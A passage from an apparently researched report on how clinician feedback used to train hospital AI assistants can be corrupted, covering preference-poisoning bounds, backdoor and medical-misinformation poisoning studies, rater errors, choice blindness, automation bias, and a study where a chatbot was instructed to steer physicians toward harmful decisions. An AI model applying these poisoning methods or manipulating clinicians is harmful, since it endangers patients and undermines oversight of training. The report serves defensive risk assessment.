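Here w is the list of weights that produces the target behaviour, and G is the gradient of the training loss on the honest data at those weights. G roughly measures how strongly training on the honest data would move the weights away from the target. The constant 0.28 is the largest value that x/(1 + e^x) can take, and it limits how much one false pair can contribute. G is a sum over the honest pairs, so doubling the number of honest pairs of the same kind about doubles the number of false pairs needed to cancel them. The corresponding limit for DPO also grows with the size of the honest dataset.

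These are upper bounds, so that many false pairs are enough, but a clever attacker might need fewer. Nika and colleagues also derive a lower bound for DPO, but its formula subtracts the number of honest pairs. When the honest dataset is large, the bound is negative and doesn't rule out an attack of any size.

The upper bounds in this earlier work prove only that a number of false pairs proportional to the size of the original dataset is enough for an attack. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) overstates this result by describing it as showing that an attacker needs that many.

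Yang and colleagues study an attacker who can't add pairs and can only flip existing labels. In their simplified form of DPO, each flip shifts the training gradient by a fixed amount that can't exceed 2β, where β is DPO's scaling coefficient. To reach the target exactly, the flips must cancel g, the gradient of the DPO loss on the honest data at the target. This gives a true minimum:

number of flips ≥ (length of g) / (2β).

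For example, with β at 0.1 and a g of length 4, no attack with fewer than 20 flips can succeed. The number needed may be much higher, because the available labels may not push in the required direction. Yang and colleagues also prove conditions that each guarantee, at least in the simplified model, that no choice of K flips can succeed. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a model that meets none of them may still be safe against K flips.

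Yang and colleagues tested their method for finding effective flips on real human preferences from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, using one set of 50 comparisons and another of 401. They built the target for each set from flips they had planted themselves, 7 in the smaller set and 10 in the larger. In the matched test on the smaller set, the method recovered all seven planted flips, and the resulting model was about 19 times farther from a clean model than from the target. The tests therefore show that an attacker can find a small effective set of flips when one exists, but not that seven flips would be enough for a goal the attacker chose freely.

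The two theories give the same advice about honest data. Apart from a small term that keeps the model near its starting point, recording every honest vote twice would double g and therefore the minimum number of flips. Honest pairs about unrelated questions add much less protection, because their pushes largely cancel if the attacker wants the model to keep its normal answers to those questions.

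### Whether the number or the share matters

Abtahi and colleagues based their health-care scenarios on the claim that a few hundred poisoned samples are enough to change a model, whatever the dataset's size. In the largest experiment behind this idea, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, which taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger.

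The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the attack didn't depend on poisoning a fixed share of the text.

Souly and colleagues found much the same when they fine-tuned finished models on questions and answers. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger appeared. A given number of poisoned examples worked about as well among 100,000 clean examples as among 1,000. GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, showed the same pattern.

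None of this was preference feedback, though, and the other results fit the claim less well. In the headline experiment by Hilel and colleagues, 1,000 false ratings raised the model's preference for the false headline by 58 points when mixed with 2,000 ordinary ratings and by 41 points when mixed with 10,000. The share of false ratings fell from 33% to 9%, so dilution helped, but far less than one would expect if only the share mattered. *PoisonBench* can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned pairs from that of their share, because the dataset stayed the same size and both rose together.

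*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) used poisoned fine-tuning data to train a model to adopt a certain persona when a particular name appeared. Adding clean examples to a fixed set of 600 poisoned ones could strengthen the effect, which peaked at an intermediate share of poisoned examples. Extra training steps did not cause the increase. With the total number of examples and steps held constant, the model adopted the persona 77.3% of the time with 600 poisoned examples and 7.7% of the time with 100.

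The kind of clean data also made a large difference. In a set of 5,000 examples with 200 poisoned ones, the model learned the persona when the clean examples resembled the poisoned ones, but almost never showed it when they were general instructions. Perhaps similar examples without the name help the model learn when the false lesson applies. If so, honest ratings on other diabetes drugs could make a backdoor for metformin more precise, though nobody seems to have tested this with preference pairs.

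Whether the clean data contradict the false lesson explains much of the disagreement. Ordinary documents are unlikely to contain an attacker's trigger followed by sensible text, so training a language model on more of them provides little evidence against the backdoor. The clean ratings in *LLM Hypnosis* came from a dataset Zephyr had already trained on, and they presumably contained nothing about wags or the false headlines. Clinicians' ratings can contradict a false lesson, because several honest doctors may vote on the same question as the attacker.

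The metformin example shows what this does to the arithmetic. Suppose honest doctors split 80 to 20 in favour of checking the kidneys, and an attacker can only add votes for the other answer. If ratings on other questions have no effect on this one, the attacker needs the following:

| Honest pairs on metformin | Honest pairs on everything else | False votes that reverse the majority | Their share of all pairs |
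|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 960 | 25 | 2.4% |
| 40 | 9,960 | 25 | 0.25% |
| 400 | 9,600 | 241 | 2.4% |
| 400 | 99,600 | 241 | 0.24% |

Ten times as much honest data on metformin raises the number of false votes needed to change the model from 25 to 241, which is more than the ward doctor's budget of 156. Adding the extra data on other drugs instead doesn't change the number needed.

The claim that only the number of false ratings matters, not their share of the dataset, is a fair approximation when nobody else rates the targeted cases, as with a rare drug or a trigger that honest users never type. It fails when honest people rate the same cases, because the attacker then has to outvote them. If the attacker wants only to lower the assistant's general quality, every honest pair in the dataset counters the attack, so the false ratings' share of the whole dataset becomes the better guide. A hospital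 that wants to know how exposed it is should count the honest ratings on each dangerous topic. Even in a dataset of 10,000 pairs, if only three honest ones concern a rarely used chemotherapy drug, four false ones could outvote them.

### Poisoned medical text

Several experiments have used medical material, but the main ones poisoned a model's training text rather than human feedback. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024) manipulated the output of BioGPT, a language model for biomedical text, by poisoning de-identified notes about breast-cancer patients in its training data.

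*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., *Nature Medicine*, 2025) simulates an attacker who plants misinformation in the huge collections of web text used to train language models. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens (the word fragments a model reads) with medical misinformation made the resulting models more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they matched clean models on the benchmarks that developers commonly use to test medical knowledge.

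Backdoors also work in small medical classifiers, which pick a label instead of writing text. *SCOUT* (2025) reports results for three small language models fine-tuned on poisoned data for two diagnosis tasks. Without a defence, the trigger produced the attacker's label in 69% to 100% of cases, while the models' accuracy on ordinary inputs was 79% to 92%.

These experiments show that medical subject matter gives a model no special protection, but they are weaker evidence about ratings. Someone who poisons training text can write any false sentence and have the model learn to reproduce it, whereas a ward doctor's thumbs-up only reinforces an answer the assistant has already given. *LLM Hypnosis* suggests that this restriction weakens attackers but doesn't stop them, since the false fact about wags reached 65% through ratings and 97% with full access. No published experiment appears to have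 corrupted real clinicians' ratings and measured the effect on a clinical model.

The evidence on text may be more relevant to the X-ray reader's billing codes, because a false code acts as a training label and directly trains the model on what to output. However, a classifier that reads symptoms may respond to false labels differently from an X-ray model, and the rates in *SCOUT* depend on a trigger that billing staff would have no reason to add.

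### From small open models to current ones

Nearly all the models in these experiments are open ones with at most 14 billion parameters. The main exception is GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI has long since replaced. *PoisonBench* gives no reason to expect that size alone protects newer models. Souly and colleagues go further and argue that attacks get easier as models grow, because larger training sets offer more places to insert poison while the attacker's task stays about the same. But they tested only models of up to 13 billion parameters and simple behaviours such as gibberish and switching languages. They leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data.

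Hilel and colleagues acknowledge that companies may already filter feedback in ways they don't disclose, a defence that the experiments lack. They also tested only one model and a handful of false statements, so their percentages are poor predictions for a commercial assistant. But they point to OpenAI's disclosure in 2025 that training on users' feedback had unexpectedly made a model sycophantic, or too eager to please. Although no attacker was involved, the episode shows that ordinary ratings can change a large deployed model in a way its developers didn't intend.

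Some newer training methods don't use human preferences. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them by a fixed rule, and training favours the better ones. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this as essentially robust to preference poisoning because it uses no outside labels, but also cites an attack on GRPO in which untrusted computers generated the answers. The method also needs a rule for identifying right answers. A program can check a dose calculation, but it can't easily check whether a patient with failing kidneys should restart metformin, which is the kind of question for which hospitals want clinicians' judgement.

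How long the damage lasts is also uncertain. When Souly and colleagues trained a model for at least 1,700 more steps on clean text, a backdoor that switched the model's language slowly weakened. The speed depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data, but they had too few cases to explain why. The effect of one quarter's false votes on the drug-advice assistant might therefore fade over later updates, but a ward doctor who keeps voting the same way would renew it each quarter.

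A hospital that trains its own assistant may use a model closer to the small open ones in these experiments than to the latest commercial systems. Savage and colleagues used Llama3 for their triage study, and *PoisonBench* includes models from the same family. The hospital would also need its own defences, because a commercial developer's filters would not cover feedback that the hospital itself collects and trains on.

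## Measuring the ordinary errors in clinicians' feedback

Most of the wrong labels in a hospital's feedback probably come from honest staff. The hospital needs to know how common these mistakes are, because they can spoil a model without any attacker and can also hide an attacker's false labels. It can estimate the error rate by showing a clinician the same case twice, showing one case to several clinicians, or comparing readings with biopsy results or the patient's later course.

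Each method of measuring clinicians' errors misses some of them. Suppose a radiologist in the hospital network makes random mistakes on 10% of yes-or-no labels. If she rereads each film a few weeks later, after forgetting it, her two answers will differ on 18% of films, because either reading can be the wrong one (2 × 10% × 90%). But if she always mistakes a certain kind of scar for pneumonia, her two answers will match. A colleague's reading could reveal that mistake, unless the colleague makes it too. A biopsy or a later scan could reveal a mistake they share, but doctors order those tests mostly for patients who already look ill, so if a radiologist calls a film normal and the patient never returns, nobody finds out whether she missed something.

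Few questions about drugs can be settled by a test as decisive as a biopsy. The network can still check whether doctors answer consistently by repeating some preference pairs with the answers in reverse order, which also shows whether doctors tend to pick whichever answer comes first.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two radiologists read the same 100 films for pneumonia.

| | Second reader: yes | Second reader: no | Total |
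|---|---|---|---|
| First reader: yes | 10 | 7 | 17 |
| First reader: no | 8 | 75 | 83 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

They agree on 85% of the films, which sounds good. But both say no most of the time, so they would often agree even if neither looked at the films. If they gave out the same numbers of yeses and noes at random, they would both say yes on 17% × 18% of films, or 3.1%, and both say no on 83% × 82%, or 68.1%. That makes 71.1% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, written κ, is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the readers cover:

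κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.711) / (1 − 0.711) ≈ 0.48.

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. κ also depends on how common the finding is. If the readers still differed on 15 films but agreed on 42 yeses and 43 noes, agreement would still be 85%, but κ would be 0.70. A low κ for a rare disease therefore doesn't prove that the readers are careless, and the network should keep the whole table as well as κ.

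Neither κ nor the percentage is an error rate, and estimating one requires an assumption about how mistakes arise. The simplest is that both radiologists err independently and at the same rate e, whether or not the patient has pneumonia. They then disagree when exactly one is wrong, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e). Setting this equal to the 15% disagreement rate gives an error rate of about 8%.

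The same assumption implies that about 11 of the 100 patients have pneumonia. Each radiologist would correctly say yes for about 10 of them and wrongly say yes for about 7 of the other 89. Her overall error rate would be 8%, but about four in ten of her "yes" labels would be wrong. If the two radiologists tend to make the same mistakes, the true error rate is higher than 8%, because they agree on those mistakes.

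If the X-ray reader learns from 20,000 films a quarter, each labelled by one radiologist, an 8% error rate means about 1,600 wrong labels. The overworked radiologist in the threat table could add another 300, which would raise the disagreement rate between readers by less than two percentage points. Double-reading 300 random films would measure that rate only to within about four points either way, so the network would have to double-read a sample of his dismissals to notice his false labels.

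### Eleven consultants and sixty patients

Clinicians' disagreements can carry over into models trained on their labels. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) used labels from 11 intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital. Each consultant had rated the same 60 patient snapshots on a scale from A (relatively stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability). Each snapshot contained six values, including heart rate, blood pressure and the doses of two drugs.

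The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings and ran all 11 on 2,600 snapshots from HiRID, an intensive-care dataset from elsewhere. Agreement between pairs of models (κ) averaged 0.255 and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. The models should have given much the same ratings if the consultants had differed only trivially. Other standard types of model gave comparable results.

Sylolypavan and colleagues describe an average of 0.255 as "minimal" agreement. They also report Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, and call its value of 0.236 "fair". The two labels come from different conventional scales, so it is safer to compare the numbers.

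Half of the HiRID snapshots came from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the last hour before a patient died. The researchers counted A as the right rating for the survivors and E for those who died. The models did badly by that standard, and the one trained on the first consultant's ratings was right for only 337 of the 1,300 survivors and 229 of the 1,300 who died. But a patient can be gravely ill without dying within the hour, so a mismatch doesn't prove that a rating was wrong.

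The measured disagreement also depended on the scoring. When the researchers averaged predictions over five hours and used looser cut-offs, average κ rose to 0.587 for patients who died but was still only 0.284 for survivors. With 60 training cases, a few unusual ratings can change a model considerably. The hospital network's quarterly updates use far more data, so its models might differ less if the consultants' differences were mostly random.

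Low agreement is common in other specialties. Sylolypavan and colleagues cite earlier κ values of 0.38 for experts reading recordings of brain activity, 0.34 for pathologists classifying breast lesions and 0.28 for psychiatrists diagnosing major depression. For annotators who looked for pneumonia in chest X-ray reports, κ was 0.085. Their task is the closest to the X-ray reader's, although they read reports instead of films.

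*Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* examined how well people recognise skin that moisture has softened around a wound. Their judgements varied, but agreement was higher among people who had plenty of relevant training and were fairly self-confident. At least part of the disagreement presumably came from lack of skill, which a hospital can remedy with training.

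### Mistakes and legitimate disagreement

Two careful, honest and competent people can give different answers to the same question without either answer being corrupted. A disagreement rate therefore overstates how much feedback is corrupted.

Two of the Glasgow consultants show how hard the distinction can be. One placed two of the 60 cases in the middle category, C, and six in E, while the other placed 22 in C and one in E. Each rated consistently enough for a model to reproduce their ratings fairly well, but agreement between the two models was low (κ = 0.27). Sylolypavan and colleagues think that such differences may be valid and clinically useful, and warn that cleaning the labels or taking a majority vote can erase them.

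The researchers call a set of ratings "learnable" if a model trained on some of them can predict the rest. Scores on this test (F1, the measure used in the triage study) ranged from 0.50 to 0.77 across the 11 consultants. The test needs no repeated cases, so consultants have fewer cases to rate. However, 60 cases may be too few for a model to learn a subtle rule, so a consultant who applies one could score as badly as a consultant who applies no rule. Repeating cases distinguishes the two more directly, and the researchers plan to do this in later work.

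The network could combine these checks when the drug-advice assistant's raters disagree. After the 8-to-2 vote for rechecking kidney function before restarting metformin, for example, it could wait a few weeks and show the two dissenters the same pair of answers. If one now chooses the recheck, her first vote may well have been a slip. The other might repeat his choice and explain that he assumed kidney function was only mildly reduced, while his colleagues assumed it was worse. Because the question described kidney function only as poor, neither side has made a mistake, and the network should rewrite the question before asking anyone to vote on it again.

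The Glasgow results are a better argument for measuring inconsistency among clinicians before training on anyone's corrections than for having humans correct AI-generated labels. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets*, a review, concludes that the results prove the need for human correction, but the people making the corrections would be clinicians too, with the same slips and differences of judgement.

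### Raters who defend a choice they did not make

Psychological research on choice blindness suggests that a hospital might not be able to check its records reliably by asking doctors to confirm their earlier choices. In one experiment, people chose between two photographs of faces, and the experimenters secretly handed them the one they had rejected. The participants failed to notice 87% of the swaps, and often gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

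Wenbin Wu applied the method to AI feedback in *Aligning to Illusions*, published in March 2026. Fifty online raters each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from HH-RLHF, the public collection of conversations also used in *PoisonBench*. After some choices, a new page showed only one response, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked the rater to explain why. Four times per rater, the page showed the rejected response instead.

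Raters pointed out the swap in 18 of 200 cases, so 91% went unreported. Of the 50 raters, 39 missed all four of their swaps. One rater had chosen an answer explaining why people call Lucifer the morning star. When shown the other answer in its place, which described Lucifer as a planet, the rater praised it as specific and accurate.

Raters didn't report 91% of the swaps, but this doesn't mean that 91% of preferences are arbitrary. In 42 cases, or 21%, the rater's explanation defended the content of the swapped response. In 71 cases, it was too vague to match either response. In the other 69, it matched the response the rater had originally picked, so many raters remembered something of their real preference without objecting to the swap. Nine raters who had reported no swaps described the trick when asked about it in a questionnaire afterwards.

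The experiment doesn't measure how often stored preferences are wrong, because ordinary rating software doesn't swap people's choices. The raters agreed with the labels already in HH-RLHF only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, which is a more direct sign of unstable preferences.

For the hospital, the experiment is most relevant to stored records. If someone on the vendor's staff flipped votes, and the network then asked each doctor to confirm the "preferred" answer, many doctors might approve the flipped record. A better check would show both answers again without indicating which one the doctor had picked.

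The raters were not clinicians, and they had little at stake in the responses they compared. A cardiologist might notice at once if the screen showed a dangerous dose as her choice. Wu also points out that commercial rating software often keeps both responses visible and doesn't ask for written reasons, either of which could change the result. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with doctors judging medical answers.

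Language models that replace the raters can be persuaded to abandon their own choices. Wu told 15 models, calmly and falsely, that they had preferred the other response. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33% of the time. When Wu asked for a choice without reasons, which left the model none to refer back to, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Open pressure was far more effective than the false claim. When the user said that the other response was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a hospital would have to test them before relying on their votes.

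### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu also swapped labels in training data, but mostly at random, unlike the targeted attacks on language models, and measured the effect on reward models. Wu reversed between 10% and 50% of 160,800 training preference pairs from HH-RLHF, trained two small models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, and tested both on 8,552 unaltered pairs.

One measure of success was the reward margin, the average difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. It halved when about 16.3% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. Accuracy, the usual measure, is the share of test pairs in which the preferred response scores higher. For the smaller model, accuracy barely changed until the corruption was extreme.

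| Labels swapped at random | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points | Test pairs ranked differently from the clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11.3% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 43.7% |

With 10% of labels swapped, the model ranked about one pair in nine differently, yet accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Most of the changes cancelled out because the model corrected nearly as many pairs as it newly got wrong. A hospital that checked only overall accuracy could miss a new mistake about metformin if the model had improved on a question about antibiotics.

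The margin falls faster than accuracy partly because accuracy depends only on which of two answers has the higher Bradley-Terry score, and random flips shrink the gap between the scores well before they change which answer scores higher.

A smaller margin may do no harm when a system only has to pick the better answer, but it matters more in RLHF because it weakens the reward relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. To see whether corrupted reward models made worse choices, Wu had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model pick the response it scored highest. A clean reward model then scored the picks. With clean labels, picking the best of 64 raised this score by 0.335. With half the labels swapped, the picks scored essentially no better than random ones, although the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it had more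 responses to choose from.

Total failure at 50% is unsurprising, since labels that are right half the time contain no information about which response is better. The judge was trained on the same dataset as the models it judged, so the test is a more reliable measure of how far a model departs from the clean model than of what people would have preferred.

The effect of the errors depended heavily on which pairs they affected. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins (the close pairs), both models lost nearly all of their reward margin, but reversing the 30% with the largest margins (the clear pairs) left much of it intact. For the smaller model, errors on close pairs changed the ranking of 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for errors on clear pairs. This is a little surprising, because training gives extra weight to votes that contradict the model, and a reversed vote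 on a clear pair contradicts it strongly. Wu's explanation is that a reward model learns a disproportionate amount from close pairs.

If the finding holds for clinical feedback, an average error rate is a poor measure of the damage errors do. Clinicians probably make more of their mistakes on borderline cases, and a decision can be dangerous even when the vote on it is close. The network should double-read borderline films and closely contested drug questions more often than other cases, and report the error rates for these two groups separately.

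The exact thresholds are unlikely to transfer. Wu notes that commercial reward models usually have at least 7 billion parameters and may tolerate more corruption, as the larger of the two test models did. Wu also estimates that 10% to 15% of the labels in HH-RLHF were wrong before the experiment began, so the deliberate swaps came on top of those errors.

Software can also cause errors on this scale. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, the dataset used in several of the poisoning experiments. When its maintainers corrected the ratings, the preferred response changed in nearly half of all examples. The bug went unnoticed for months after release, until someone inspected the data by hand. Reviewers who reread a sample of cases can find such a fault only if they compare their answers with those stored in the database.

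### Misplaced clicks and boxes

The X-ray reader's radiologists also correct outlines. κ is a poor measure of agreement on outlines because nearly every pixel lies outside them, which makes chance agreement very high. Researchers usually measure overlap instead. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area inside both outlines by the area inside at least one. The Dice score divides twice the shared area by the sum of the two outlines' areas. If two outlines of 100 pixels each share 80 pixels, IoU is 80/120, or 0.67, and Dice is 160/200, or 0.80.

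Many tools now offer interactive segmentation, which lets a radiologist guide an outline without drawing all of it. *nnInteractive* (Isensee, Rokuss and colleagues, 2025) describes one for 3D scans. The user clicks, scribbles or draws a loose loop on a single 2D slice. The software adds these marks to the scan as extra layers, keeping "include this" separate from "leave this out", and a neural network turns the result into a 3D outline. If the outline is wrong, the user adds another mark. The network then receives its previous outline along with the new mark, and the software reduces the strength of the older marks by 10%.

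Developers train and test such tools largely on simulated clicks. nnInteractive's simulated clicks have two settings. In one, the chance of a click at a point is proportional to D⁸, where D is the point's distance from the edge of the region that needs correcting. A point half as deep as the centre is therefore 256 times less likely to receive a click than the centre is. In the other setting, the chance is proportional to D, so the same point is half as likely to receive a click as the centre.

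Standard tests assume that people click at the point furthest from the edge of the largest error. In *TETRIS*, Moskalenko, Shakhuro and colleagues (2024) collected 1,800 real clicks on everyday photographs and found that they landed, on average, 15% to 18% of the object's diagonal away from that point. Moving a click slightly could make the outline much worse, for instance when a model selected one slice of pepperoni instead of the whole pizza.

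The researchers then searched for the best and worst sequences of ten valid clicks. For a large version of SAM, a widely used segmentation model from Meta, average IoU on their photographs was 93.9% with good clicks and 88.9% with bad ones. The gap shrank as clicks accumulated, so users could usually make up for bad early clicks by adding more.

Bad clicks also waste time. Antonov, Moskalenko and colleagues (2024), in *RClicks*, gathered 475,544 real clicks on photographs and trained a model to imitate them. With the model's clicks, tools needed 5% to 29% more clicks to reach an IoU of 90% than in standard tests. Clicks in the least likely places raised the number needed by 3% to 79% over clicks in the most likely places, depending on the tool and the images. A busy radiologist may give up before making the extra clicks.

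Moskalenko, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026), in *BREPS*, asked 2,500 online workers to draw boxes around objects in images, some of them medical, with 50 people marking each image. When a basic version of SAM used these boxes, its average IoU was 83% on heart scans and 61% on breast ultrasound images, with a standard deviation between users of about 10 points for both. The workers had seen which region to select before drawing, so the spread came mostly from how they drew the boxes rather than from disagreement about anatomy. Half of the boxes were drawn on phones, where people were less precise. Radiologists might draw more carefully, but some clinicians use phones too.

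Isensee and colleagues report better results for nnInteractive. In their user study, a radiologist used it to outline 12 tumours that a resident and a specialist had already outlined by hand. The two doctors' outlines had a median Dice score of 0.842 against each other. The tool-assisted outlines scored 0.853 against the resident's and 0.794 against the specialist's. Each took about three minutes, compared with more than ten by hand. Isensee and colleagues found no significant differences in agreement and concluded that the tool performs at expert level. Twelve tumours are too few to support that conclusion, because a test this small could easily miss a real difference. Their main experiments also don't measure what happens when a radiologist clicks in the wrong place.

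An outside comparison gave a lower figure. *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026) cites a study at several institutions that tested tools on tumours in five parts of the body. Averaged over different kinds of clicks and boxes, the median Dice score was 0.75 for nnInteractive, 0.70 for MedSAM 2 (a medical version of SAM) and 0.54 for the ordinary SAM 2.

Some differences between outlines are not errors. A click on the liver might mean the liver with its tumour, the liver without it or, if the click falls on the tumour, the tumour alone. Isensee and colleagues trained their network on varied labels so that further clicks can show which the user wants. In radiotherapy, doctors also outline tissue where cancer may have spread invisibly. *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* notes that guidelines and clinical reasoning define such targets, and that clicks alone can't convey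 them. Two careful oncologists could therefore draw different outlines on the same scan, and the network should record which guideline each followed.

### When a correction becomes training data

In these tools, a misplaced click changes the outline on the current scan but not the neural network's parameters, and the radiologist can see the result and fix it. The error becomes lasting when the hospital saves the finished outline and trains a model on it. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* describes a program that routinely trains on user input, Cellpose 2.0, which outlines cells and learns from a user's small corrections immediately.

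A saved outline can contain the model's mistakes as well as the user's. Antonov and colleagues assumed that people stop correcting an outline once its IoU reaches about 95%. The remaining error may be the model's, but saving the outline marks it as correct. The radiologist may also have accepted a poor edge because the system suggested it, which is a separate problem that needs its own safeguards.

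Training on thousands of saved outlines partly cancels random errors, but not a shared habit, such as drawing outlines too large at one of the network's hospitals. Suppose the radiologists there outline a round shadow 20 millimetres across and add 2 millimetres all the way round. Their outlines cover 44% more area than the shadow, but the Dice score against a correct outline is still 0.82, close to the 0.842 between the resident and the specialist in the nnInteractive study. Someone checking only the overlap would mistake the habit for ordinary disagreement, and the X-ray reader would learn to draw every such shadow too large.

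The network can catch this by recording the direction of each difference. If radiologists at two hospitals outline the same films independently and differ only by random error, each hospital's outline should be the larger one about half the time. If one hospital's outlines are larger on 90 films out of 100, the hospitals have different habits, and comparing a sample of the outlines with CT scans of the same patients could show which hospital is closer to the true size.

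## Keeping the system's own advice out of the feedback

A system can distort the feedback it learns from even when every clinician is careful and honest. The radiologists who correct the X-ray reader usually see its answer before they give their own, and clinicians tend to agree with an answer they have already seen. A ward doctor who rates the drug-advice assistant has just read its reasoning, and a conversation with a model can change a clinician's judgement. A prediction can also lead to treatment that changes the patient's outcome, and the hospital may later use that outcome as the label for the prediction.

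### Agreeing with the answer on the screen

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a suggestion because it comes from an automated system. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting categories. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave them reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

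| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, because the AI system was simulated. The comparison also doesn't show how well the radiologists would have read the same images alone.

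In a pilot study by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham, ten readers read a set of mammograms unaided and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. On cancers that the tool had missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%. When the tool marked something harmless, they cleared 39% of these healthy patients, up from 21%. If a hospital trained the tool on such readings, many of the cancers it had missed would be labeled "normal".

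Experience protected readers from incorrect AI advice in one small test. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports on nine readers who looked for aneurysms (bulging arteries) in brain scans. When AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated only 23% of the scans as unremarkable, down from 63% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both with and without AI.

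Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors stop trusting a bad system once they see its patients' results. They ran two experiments with 223 people who had said on a recruitment website that they were physicians. In the first, 105 of them treated 60 fictitious patients for an invented disease. An AI label described half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

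The physicians learned immediately whether each patient had recovered, but they gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and only 56% of the others. They then rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 in the first group and 51 in the second, although the correct answer for both was 50. They rated the reliability of the AI's classification at 3.65 out of 5 on average, where 3 meant neutral. A hospital that collected such scores as feedback would have counted a worthless classification as fairly good.

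The physicians' choices helped hide the error. They gave the drug less often to patients the AI had labeled "less sensitive", so those patients recovered less often. Applying the true recovery rates to the average treatment rates gives overall recovery rates of about 48% in that group and 65% in the other. A hospital that recorded the AI labels and the recoveries, but not who received the drug, would find that its data seemed to confirm the false labels.

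In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, although the correct rating was zero.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* advises caution about applying these results to real decisions. The physicians had no patient histories or test results, so only the AI label distinguished one patient from another. A doctor on a ward has much more information about each patient, but rarely sees the results of 60 similar treatments in a row.

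Explaining the model's reasoning may not help much. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) describes a study of about 450 doctors, nurses and physician assistants who diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy was 73% without AI. It was 11.3 percentage points lower than that when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, and 9.1 points lower when they also saw explanations, which could show, for example, that the model had based a diagnosis of heart failure on body fat.

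Other studies are more favourable. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics, where a classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of physicians whose patients had used the chatbot from those of other physicians. This is evidence against wholesale copying, though physicians who adopted good suggestions might have written similar notes without them. In a dermatology study published in August 2026, primary care physicians remained about as accurate when an AI tool gave bad advice with a convincing explanation. But *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, adds that physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own opinion.

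Automation bias varies with the task and the person, but even a moderate amount can distort a training set. Suppose the X-ray reader is wrong on 2,000 of a quarter's 20,000 films, and the radiologists correct 1,200 of these errors and accept 800. If they make no other mistakes, the stored labels contain 800 errors, all identical to the model's. The model's true accuracy is 90%, but its accuracy measured against these labels is 94%. Double reading won't reveal the problem if both radiologists see the model's output, because they may accept the same mistake and agree with each other more than they would have without it.

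### Steering a doctor through conversation

A conversational model can also answer a doctor's doubts and influence a whole series of decisions. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 225 physicians from 42 countries, all working in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar disorders. The physicians used an AI model to help them make diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymised cases. They did not know that the researchers had instructed the model to steer them towards harmful options in one condition and correct ones in the other. An expert panel had agreed on both sets of options, and every physician worked under both conditions.

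| | Helpful instructions | Harmful instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

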